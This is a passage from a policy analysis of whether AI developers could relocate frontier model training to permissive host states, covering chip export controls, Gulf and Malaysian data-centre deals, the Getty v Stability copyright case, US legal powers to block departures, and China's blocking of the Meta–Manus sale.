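Location checks could add another constraint. A trusted server sends a chip a request and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply received within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because congested networks also cause delays. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software of this kind, starting with its Blackwell chips. But customers choose whether to install it, and buyers of diverted chips presumably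 would not. The company has publicly rejected building a remote off switch into its chips.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad, but it had not become law by the end of that year. BIS's November 2026 rule relies instead on records that sellers collect from data centres. Even compulsory location checks would mainly catch chips that had left their declared site. They would not flag a haven that had imported its chips lawfully and later relaxed its AI laws.

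### How large a cluster could each source support?

The table converts the quantities above into 100-day training runs at 30 per cent utilisation, which is generous for mixed or unfamiliar hardware. It assumes the Egyptian bid is for the 910C.

| Supply | H100-equivalents | Share of the chips for a Grok 4-sized run | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's bid in Egypt | 1,600 | 1% | 4 × 10²⁴ |
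| Median case of alleged diversion | 2,200 | 1% | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest case apart from Supermicro and Megaspeed | 10,000 | 5% | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek's planned Huawei site | 81,000 | 41% | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Supermicro, if every alleged chip arrived | 141,000 | 72% | 4 × 10²⁶ |

A small state that relied on diverted chips could plausibly assemble several thousand H100-equivalents, and perhaps a few tens of thousands with money and luck. Ten thousand would be enough to repeat a training run of GPT-4's estimated size. Reaching a hundred thousand would take an operation on the scale alleged in the Supermicro case, with all the chips going to one buyer.

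Huawei's current exports would support even less. If Beijing treated a haven as generously as it treats DeepSeek, the site could complete about two fifths of a Grok 4-sized training run in 100 days, or the whole run in about eight months. Filling a site like the full Stargate UAE would take about four million Ascend 950s, several times the number of its main accelerator that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026.

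## What have the Gulf states and Malaysia gained by hosting, and what have they conceded?

Small and mid-sized states planning gigawatt sites depend on chips that the United States allows them to have, because neither diverted chips nor Huawei's exports would fill a site that large. The United Arab Emirates negotiated for those chips directly with the US government. Malaysia let foreign companies bring them in and faced most of the American conditions only afterwards.

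### Why build abroad at all?

An American developer that wants a gigawatt site at home may wait years for power. Projects totalling about 2,300 GW are queuing for grid connections in the United States, according to The National, though many will probably never be built. Local opposition adds to the delay. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that some states are considering moratoriums on new data centres and some counties already have them. Some governors are turning to taxes on the electricity these sites use. Brookings also says the United States still supplies power to new sites faster than most countries do, so a developer saves time abroad only if the host is unusually quick.

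The Gulf monarchies can act quickly and have capital. Several frontier developers depend on private investors, and Emirati and Saudi sovereign funds have invested in AI infrastructure. The US government has encouraged the trend through its American AI Exports Program, which promotes American hardware and software abroad.

Chinese developers went abroad for a simpler reason, the American chips that they could not buy at home.

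### The UAE's bargain

The UAE began making concessions well before the chips arrived. G42, the Emirati company behind Stargate UAE, is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. It used to buy Chinese hardware and invest in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023, its chief executive told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Under US pressure, it also gave up its stakes in Chinese firms, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Doing so let G42 keep its access to Nvidia chips and secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

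The agreement announced during President Trump's visit in May 2025 went further. The UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, but deliveries had to keep pace with Emirati investment in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. Reuters reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres.

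Tying chip exports to UAE investment delayed the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, voiced frustration while the two governments were still negotiating the UAE's investment. The first licences, worth several billion dollars, came only after months of talks. In November 2025, the US government approved the export of thousands of chips on condition that the UAE gave security assurances and set up a "Regulated Technology Environment", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). Public descriptions of this system are vague, but the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says the two countries oversee the safeguards jointly. He announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026, a year after the agreement.

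Al Otaiba puts Emirati investment in the United States at $1 trillion so far, with another $1.4 trillion to follow over ten years. The promised $1.4 trillion is about two and a half times the UAE's annual GDP and 37 times the projected cost of Stargate UAE. It also covers energy and manufacturing, and Abu Dhabi's funds would presumably have invested much of it in America anyway, so not all of it should be counted as the price of the chips.

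G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the site. The UAE therefore has less control over the chips than might be expected from G42's ownership.

American and Emirati officials mostly describe the site as a place for inference. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said it will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Al Otaiba expects American technology in Abu Dhabi to serve about half the world's population. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a frontier training run there, but the first 200 MW projected by Epoch AI would be enough for a run of Grok 4's size.

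In return for its concessions, the UAE gets computing power on a scale that few countries outside the United States and China can match, but it also has to supply the electricity. Its data centres used about 3 TWh in 2025, or 2 per cent of national consumption, The National reports, and the full 5 GW campus would add demand equal to a quarter of the country's current consumption. One project under way combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with batteries to deliver 1 GW around the clock. It will cost $6.1 billion, about a sixth of what Epoch expects a gigawatt of computing to cost.

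### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia is trying to follow with Humain, a state-owned company set up in May 2025. Humain aims to have 1.7 GW of data centres in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Its known orders and tenants account for much less capacity. In October 2026, it expanded its agreement with Nvidia to cover up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 GPUs, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). An unnamed American customer would use 50 MW of that, and 70 MW still depends on final agreements. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary deal for up to 50 MW at Neom from late 2027. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) calls Nebius Humain's first international anchor customer and says Humain wants to use such contracts to raise outside money.

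The plan most relevant to a regulatory haven is a site of more than 500 MW for xAI. It would support training and running Grok, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. If the companies build it, Saudi Arabia would host training for a frontier developer, but the developer would be American and use chips approved by Washington.

### How Chinese developers came to train in Malaysia

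Malaysia attracted data centres without any comparable agreement. Singapore stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of power, and Malaysia, next door, offered cheaper electricity, tax breaks and simpler permits. Some Chinese companies came for the regional market, which analysts quoted in CNA's *Ctrl-Alt-Pivot* considered more important than geopolitics.

CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* cites a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had brought hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centres and trained models there on restricted American chips. Larger companies rented capacity from non-Chinese operators. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* cites a Financial Times report that the two companies had steadily moved training of their latest language models to Singapore, Malaysia and other countries since April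 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

ByteDance's dealings with one operator, Aolani Cloud, give an idea of the amounts involved. Aolani has leased servers with H100s to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. The two later planned to install about 500 Nvidia systems containing some 36,000 B200 chips, at a hardware cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Decoder. Using the performance figures in US export rules:

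- B200s in H100-equivalents: 36,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 82,000
- Share of a Grok 4-sized run: 82,000 ÷ 195,000 ≈ 42 per cent
- Multiple of the November 2026 licence threshold: 36,000 × 36,000 ÷ 12,000,000 = 108

ByteDance also expected to have 960 MW of data centre capacity in Johor, the state nearest Singapore, by 2027, according to ServerNews. TikTok and its other apps could use part of that, so not all of it is necessarily for training.

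The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. They could also have rented chips in the United States, but Carnegie suspects they preferred third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily on American soil. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that remote access would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of 2026, with three quarters of the data centres in South-East Asia. It had expected the share to reach 31 per cent a year later, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). The institute says this capacity is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely reveal their customers.

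Chinese companies' reactions to the November 2026 rule are further evidence that the rented chips mattered. Moonshot AI warned that losing them could lengthen the gap between its major models from six months to more than a year, according to Mint's *China's AI race* (2026). Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. But the large companies have not decided how much to move, because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

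### What Malaysia has had to accept

Malaysia had already made some concessions before November 2026. In March 2025, the United States demanded that it monitor every shipment of high-end Nvidia chips, and in July of that year Malaysia began requiring a permit to send them on to other countries. These measures applied to chips leaving Malaysia and did not stop Chinese companies from using the chips inside the country, which was legal.

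The government changed its position within a week. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. He could not see which law the company had broken if it bought GPUs for its own data centres. BIS released its new rule on 16 November. By 18 November, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix and Johari was telling data centre operators to comply with the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. After the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and its affiliates, Malaysia advised operators not to host or serve them.

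Johari said the reason was that anyone who wants American GPUs has to accept American rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

Malaysia also plans its own disclosure rules, which would require data centres to report who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. The GPU requirement would cover only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The rules are not yet law, and the government expects to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

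Until then, Malaysia knows very little about the industry it hosts. Johari told Parliament on 1 December that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and has asked Washington for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Most operators have promised their clients confidentiality. Some only rent out space and power, and may not know who ultimately uses the machines. Electricity records would help only a little. Power use alone cannot show how many accelerators a site has, according to Tom's Hardware, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The minister has not said whether officials would inspect sites or ask for serial numbers.

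The industry has nonetheless become important to Malaysia. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the government approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment. The benefit to the wider economy is smaller than this figure suggests. The industry was expected to contribute RM14.1 billion directly to GDP by 2025, less than 1 per cent of the total, and it may employ about 31,000 people by 2030. Much of the investment presumably pays for imported equipment.

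Many of the approved projects may never reach full size. Malaysia's 117 approved data centres, 55 of them operating, could together draw 23.5 GW, more than the country's average electricity use of about 20 GW. An industry source told Mustaffa that operators in the region reserve power in advance to lock in the price, with half of the capacity set aside for Chinese clients. The source also said that up to half of the signed future capacity "may not happen" under the new rules.

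American companies may fill some of the gap, since they are exempt from Malaysia's new licence requirement. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, think cloud companies facing restrictions in the United States could still move projects to Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Malaysia may then keep much of its data-centre boom, with tenants that are even more firmly under US jurisdiction.

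### Much smaller hosts

Trinidad and Tobago, with 1.5 million people, signed agreements with American technology companies in July 2026, the first of their kind in the Caribbean. It has natural gas and several undersea cables, and the announcement promised more than 5,000 jobs, according to GZERO Media (2026). But a 1 GW site would use roughly as much electricity as the whole country does now. Mauritius has 10 small telecom data centres and is paying for more cables in the hope of attracting larger data centres. Neither country is close to hosting a frontier training run, although Trinidad's gas gives it a better starting point than most islands.

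### Who has the upper hand?

A host government can cut off a site's power, seize its equipment or change the law. The supplier's government can block new chips, software support and foreign customers. The host gains leverage once the chips are in place, because the supplier can no longer withhold them and the developer has come to rely on the site.

Brookings discusses four risks for the United States in this position:

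- **Compromise.** Spies or insiders could steal model weights, sabotage the site or secretly tamper with the systems it runs.
- **Jurisdiction.** Local law may compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and even close allies have laws that do not fully match US interests.
- **Dependency.** A host could use the site as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, knowing that the developer would find it expensive to leave.
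- **Physical vulnerability.** A hostile state or armed group could attack the site, whatever the host has promised.

The UAE's leverage over OpenAI depends on how much of the company's computing power is there. The first 200 MW would equal about 15 per cent of what OpenAI used in December 2025, and probably a smaller share of what it uses now, so the company could survive losing it. The full gigawatt would exceed OpenAI's entire 2025 fleet, although the company will presumably have grown a great deal by 2028.

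Using that leverage would also seriously harm the UAE. Seizing the chips would gain it little if G42 already owns them. It would probably lose OpenAI's models and the next chip deliveries, and Washington could freeze Emirati investments in the United States, as it froze Russian central bank reserves in 2022. The investments that helped the UAE get chips therefore also make it riskier for the UAE to defy the United States.

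Malaysia has less to bargain with than the Gulf states. It has no large stake in American AI companies, and cloud companies can build in several neighbouring countries if Malaysia becomes difficult to work with. Its behaviour in November is consistent with this.

Washington's fear of losing hosts to China gives them one advantage before they sign a deal. Amos Hochstein, a former US energy envoy, argued in Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) that the United States should court allies who might otherwise drift into China's sphere of influence. This fear helps a state get chips, but the threat of turning to China is weaker afterwards, because China could not replace a gigawatt's worth of American chips any time soon.

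### The drone strikes of 1 March 2026

Data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to physical attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The attacks also interrupted the facilities' power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. Khazna, which is building Stargate UAE, told Khaleej Times that its own data centres kept running throughout.

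The strikes hit commercial cloud facilities, so they offer only indirect evidence about a frontier training site. A developer that kept copies of a half-trained model elsewhere could resume training after an attack if it had enough spare chips at other sites. Replacing a destroyed gigawatt site would take years and tens of billions of dollars.

Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. Besides spreading the rest of the campus over several locations, Emirati officials are considering underground halls, interceptors, electronic jamming and blast-resistant concrete. They may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. Brookings doubts that such measures would reliably withstand a long campaign by cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

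Iran struck Gulf states that host American forces, so the alliance that brings the UAE its chips also makes its data centres a target. A neutral haven might be safer from such attacks, but it would have no American air defences against them and a weaker claim to American chips.

### Data embassies

Governments can partly remedy the jurisdiction risk with a data embassy. The host agrees that another state's law will govern all or part of a data centre on its soil. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in 2017. Estonia keeps copies of essential government records in Luxembourg so that its government can keep working after an invasion or a cyberattack. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission.

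Two Gulf states have tried to extend the idea to businesses. A 2018 Bahraini law allows data that foreign customers store in the country's data centres to be governed by the law of the customers' home states. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies use data centres there under foreign law.

A developer using a data embassy would be more likely to bring strict rules with it than to escape them. A US company in a Saudi data centre governed by US law would still be subject to its home rules. In theory, it could seek an arrangement under the law of a more permissive third state, but both that state and the host would have to agree, and the US government would keep its authority over the company and the chips. Legal immunity also would not guarantee the data centre's electricity supply. It could, however, make an international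 limit on training harder to enforce, since inspectors might need permission from the state whose law applies as well as from the host.

### Has any host offered laxer AI safety rules?

None of these hosts appears to have advertised weaker AI safety rules. When Brookings mentions permissive regulation in the Gulf, it means rules about where companies may build. Malaysia offered cheap power, tax breaks and quick permits. CSIS, a Washington think tank, comes closest to a contrary view. It warns that weak or missing AI governance in South-East Asia may leave blind spots, and that China has exploited them. But its example is the hard drives taken to Malaysia, which helped Chinese engineers get around export controls rather than safety rules.

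This is weak evidence about what hosts would do if other countries became strict. The United States had set no legal limit on how large or capable a model its companies could train, so a host could hardly attract American developers by promising not to impose one. The hosts also had a reason to promise more security instead of less regulation, because they needed Washington to trust them with the chips.

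## Would an established developer leave to escape regulation, and could it?

If hosts have not advertised lighter safety rules, that may be partly because few developers have tried to escape safety rules. The Chinese companies that trained models in South-East Asia were avoiding another country's rules. Copyright offers better evidence about developers escaping their own country's rules, because a training run can be lawful in one country and legally doubtful in another.

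### Copyright and the place of training

Developers train models on copies of books, pictures and articles, and each copy falls under the copyright law of the country where it is made. Mondaq's *Training and deploying AI models around the world* compares the exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Japan and Singapore allow it for commercial purposes, as does the EU unless the copyright owner opts out. The UK allows it only for non-commercial research, and American courts decide case by case.

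One claim in the High Court case *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) depended on where a model was trained. Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of copying its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability did not deny copying them but said it had done so on computers outside the UK. A judge let the claim go to trial because Stability had its main place of business and many of its developers in Britain (DLA Piper, 2025). By the end of the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the claim (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*).

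University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that UK copyright law will not reach companies that train models abroad. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* is more cautious. It attributes the collapse of Getty's claim partly to Stability's limited records and Getty's mistakes in the rush to trial, so a better-documented claim might succeed.

Getty also argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into Britain by offering the finished model there. The judge rejected this because the model does not store the pictures. She then gave Getty permission to appeal, and said the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a company that trains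 abroad could still be liable for supplying the model in Britain, and would gain much less from choosing where to train.

The case provides little evidence of motive. Most of the training took place in the United States, which had plenty of chips to rent, and Getty is suing Stability there as well. A developer that cared mainly about copyright would have chosen Japan. No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its training there to avoid copyright claims, although the sums at stake are large. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books, roughly three times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4.

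### Threats to leave

AI companies have talked about leaving more often than they have left. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It has since opened offices in several EU cities, and in 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. In 2024 Meta withheld some new Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, which was much cheaper than moving. It later refused to sign the code but kept its European business.

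OpenAI gave a similar warning in August 2024, when it opposed California's SB 1047 and said the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not help developers avoid the bill, because it also covered companies based outside California. The governor vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of the leading developers appears to have left California because of SB 53.

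Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* describes relocation as a threat that AI companies have already tried to use to bargain against regulation. A company whose threat works doesn't have to leave, so the fact that they all stayed does not prove that they were all bluffing. The rules that passed were also mild, so nobody has yet seen how a developer would react to a law that forbids its next model.

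Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, after Elon Musk fought a county's pandemic closures. It kept its Californian factory, and in 2023 it opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. Most of what Tesla had in California stayed there, even though the move was within one country and required no export licences or visas.

### Rules that follow the product

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is and wherever it trained the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A developer that moved from Paris to Abu Dhabi would have the same duties as long as it sold to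 Europeans. It could escape them only by giving up the European market, which it could do without moving.

The Act also tries to close the copyright gap by requiring providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs. According to the preamble, this applies wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe by copying under laxer law elsewhere. It is unclear whether this can be enforced, because a preamble does not itself create duties and copyright law normally applies only within the territory that enacted it.

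Experience in finance suggests that a country with a large market can penalize a company that has no fixed home. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that long claimed to have no headquarters, agreed in 2023 to pay US authorities more than $4 billion, largely because it had served American customers without following American rules.

Rules of this kind work only against companies that want to sell in the market they cover. The AI Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a laboratory could build a dangerous system abroad and use it only internally without breaking the Act. A developer that gives its weights away and has no assets in Europe would also be hard to fine. A small country cannot copy the approach, because a company would rather leave its market than redesign a model.

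### Could Washington stop a company from leaving?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a US developer would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property abroad to escape regulation, because the US government would still have leverage over it if it kept using American cloud providers. Redwood also argues that the president could block most of that move without asking Congress, and probably would.

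Moving a chip out of the United States counts as an export even if its owner stays the same, so the government can forbid it under export rules. A US developer can currently ship accelerators to Iceland without a licence, but BIS could require one by writing to the company. The developer might instead leave behind its old chips, which lose their value within a few years, and buy new ones abroad. Redwood replies that Washington could press manufacturers not to sell to it, because they depend on American equipment and software. This part of the argument is strong, because the rules on foreign-made chips already give BIS most of the power it would need.

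Redwood argues that the US could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) against a departing developer's finances. The act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The US has already used it to restrict American investment in foreign chip companies. A developer that became foreign would fall within the act's scope. A freeze would cut it off from American banks and investors, and from any foreign bank that wants to keep doing business in the United States, so it would soon struggle to pay salaries.

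Courts might narrow this power. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Redwood considers that ruling very different, because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is a prohibition. The distinction seems sound, since the act plainly allows blocking transactions. A company would do better to argue that a decision taken in San Francisco is not a threat from abroad, or that model weights are "informational materials", which the act exempts. Judges cited that exemption in 2020 when they halted the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, but it appears that no court has decided whether it covers model weights. Even a company with a good case would need a quick injunction, because it could run out of money before the final judgment.

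Redwood's claim that moving the intellectual property would be illegal is weaker. The November 2026 rule removed the export control on weights, so the government would need a new order to stop a company from sending them abroad. Redwood also argues that a very capable model appearing abroad with no large training run to explain it would arouse suspicion, and that the company's leaders could then face arrest if a ban was in force.

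Redwood's claim that most of the developers' computing power is in the United States fits the national figures, though Redwood says it did not find good estimates for every company. At the end of 2025, countries other than the US and China together had perhaps 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If Anthropic or OpenAI had left, it would have needed a third to a half of that. Chinese customers already rent much of this capacity, and American companies operate many of the sites.

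A company of this size could not leave secretly. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate, and the banks, shippers and cloud companies that helped them would risk prosecution. It also could not smuggle the hardware, since OpenAI's fleet is about 800 times the size of the median case of alleged diversion. The model weights would be easier to hide, and one employee could copy them, but a frontier company would need a large cluster to make much use of the copy.

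All these powers are discretionary, so Redwood also has to show that a president would use them. It compares the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and cites the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls AI dominance a "national security imperative". Redwood argues that the same White House's decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China is a different case, because those sales profit American companies and can be stopped later, whereas a developer that has left is hard to bring back. Moving to an ally might not help either, since Washington has pressed friendly governments before over bank secrecy, Iran and chip exports. This argument is plausible, but it is a political forecast and much less certain than the legal points.

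### Gigawatts and investors

In March 2026, Anton Leicht reached a similar conclusion in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, with more attention to economics. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its models. The designation would bar the company from contracts with the Pentagon and with other defence contractors. Some Europeans and Canadians suggested inviting Anthropic to move.

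Leicht thinks it is a mistake to treat a frontier developer as a software firm whose engineers might prefer Paris. He calls frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at one 2.2 GW campus, while the EU's public supercomputers had about 57,000 accelerators in total. The most ambitious French project had only reached a preliminary agreement, and the EU's gigafactories would not operate before 2028.

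His comparison of a private campus with public machines makes Europe look weaker than it is. If Europe still has around 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, as estimated in 2025, it has about a million H100-equivalents, close to Anthropic's total. But those chips already have owners and users, so Anthropic would have to outbid nearly all of them or wait years for new sites while OpenAI kept growing at home.

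The other obstacle Leicht identifies is capital. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to do so before OpenAI. Moving would mean reassuring investors from scratch and, he expects, lead to a "lukewarm listing" in London in late 2027. Capital is a weaker obstacle than the shortage of compute. Foreign companies such as Spotify and Arm have listed in New York, so a friendly move would not have required a London listing. Abu Dhabi's funds could also pay for a developer's computing for years, although their large American investments would give them a reason not to defy Washington.

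Leicht says that if Anthropic moved abroad, the administration could quite easily use export controls to cut off its access to American data centres. Under current rules that would be harder than he suggests, because the November 2026 rule covers only chips outside the United States. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) looks like the better tool, since Amazon would be dealing with a foreign company.

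Anthropic stayed, and two months later it agreed to use all the computing power of Colossus 1 in Memphis, which tied it more closely to American sites. Leicht had also warned that a public invitation would force the company to refuse loudly to avoid further punishment, and would give it no leverage because the administration knew Anthropic could not accept.

### Leaving by degrees

A developer could try to leave gradually. Leicht wants allied democracies to attract a sizeable minority of American developers' computing, business and research by offering government contracts, tax breaks and rules on training models that are no stricter than those in the United States. If one government then acted against a company, part of the company could keep working elsewhere. He insists that Washington be consulted and allowed to set limits, because it would retaliate against anything that looked like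 poaching. Redwood expects a serious backlash even against gradual moves.

So far, the US government has encouraged American companies to build abroad. The Diffusion Rule would have required large cloud companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but that requirement was dropped. If Stargate UAE reaches a gigawatt in 2028, it will supply about 2 million H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI used worldwide in December 2025. It will draw only about half as much power as that fleet did, because its chips will be newer. But OpenAI will still be a US company. Building abroad makes it easier for a company to leave later, but leaving would still be a visible decision that the president could try to stop.

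Corporate taxation offers a precedent for moving only the legal seat. The medical device company Medtronic became Irish in 2015 by merging with a smaller Irish firm, but kept its operational headquarters in Minneapolis. In 2016, days after the US Treasury tightened its rules on such mergers, Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger that would also have made it Irish. AI developers have far fewer possible destinations than drug companies, and the US government has stronger tools than tax rules to use against them.

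Founders who start a new company abroad avoid most of these obstacles because they take no chips, weights or company money. Redwood accepts that individuals can leave with their own savings, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete. Mistral, which former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded in Paris in 2023, is consistent with both points, since the US government did not try to stop it and it has not overtaken the leading American developers. Its founders also chose the EU while the AI Act was being negotiated, so light regulation was evidently not their main priority.

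### How China reacted to Manus

Manus is the closest thing to a real test of how a home state behaves when an AI developer leaves. Its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human help, became famous in 2025. The company then moved its operations from China to Singapore, kept only core technical staff from its Chinese team and stopped serving Chinese users, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion.

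On 27 April 2026, China's economic planning agency ordered Meta and Manus, a Singapore-based AI firm, to cancel Meta's purchase of Manus. Lim (2026) reports in *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* that Beijing feared promising AI firms would leave and take their technology and talent to the United States. China also still had power over some of the firm's people. It had barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

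Meta gave way, and Manus formally became independent again on 1 September, with its founders still in charge. In October its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent and other earlier investors taking part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reports that it had even considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

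Beijing then changed the law. Since 1 July 2026, it has had a formal basis for unwinding completed overseas deals, and companies have needed approval to transfer restricted technology by sending technical staff to work abroad. Reuters' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) says the rules target "Singapore-washing", the practice of moving a Chinese company to Singapore to make it more acceptable to foreign investors. Beijing is also reportedly restricting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek (Semafor, *China tightens rules on outbound investment*).

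Manus was easier to move than a frontier developer would be, because it built its product on other companies' models and had no gigawatt site to leave behind. It left China with little trouble, and the Chinese government reacted only when an American company was about to own it. But Singapore's jurisdiction did not protect the sale, even after Meta had announced it. The United States could not copy all of China's methods, because it has no comparable practice of banning business founders from leaving. But it has more power over chips and bank transfers, which matter more to a company that trains frontier models.

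### The permissive state may be the large one

Redwood's argument depends on the president wanting to keep the company in the United States. If Congress limited the size of training runs and the president opposed the limit, he might not use his emergency powers against a developer that left to avoid it. But he could also choose not to enforce the limit, as the Trump administration did with the Diffusion Rule, and the developer would have no reason to leave. The most plausible move would then be from a strict American state to a looser one.

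The United States is already a regulatory haven for much of the world. It has most of the chips, the deepest capital markets, and no legal limit on how capable a model a company may train. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to report their largest training runs, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A British or European developer that found its own rules too strict would be more likely to consider moving to Texas than to Paraguay. Stability trained its models in the United States, though not necessarily to avoid regulation. Leicht, who proposes that allies match American freedom to train, assumes that they now have stricter rules.

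### Data centres in orbit

Under international law, a developer that put its computers in space would still be subject to a government. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over a spacecraft to the state that registers it, and requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Only a launching state may register the craft, which can mean the state that arranges the launch or the one whose territory the rocket leaves. If several states qualify, they choose one among themselves, so a permissive state could in theory become a flag of convenience for satellites. The chips would still need to reach the launch site under US export rules, and Redwood notes that the supply chain would remain a bottleneck. SpaceX, which asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, is an American company that launches mostly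 from the United States. Training would also need far more power than anything yet in orbit can supply. The International Space Station has at most about 120 kilowatts to use, and the worked example of a Grok 4-sized run needs more than a thousand times as much.

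## Could a small state attract the researchers?

A permissive state that can't attract a whole company might still hire individual researchers, because they can take what they know with them when they leave. The researchers would have to move there, since a team that only rents machines in the haven stays under its home country's law.

### How many people does a frontier model take?

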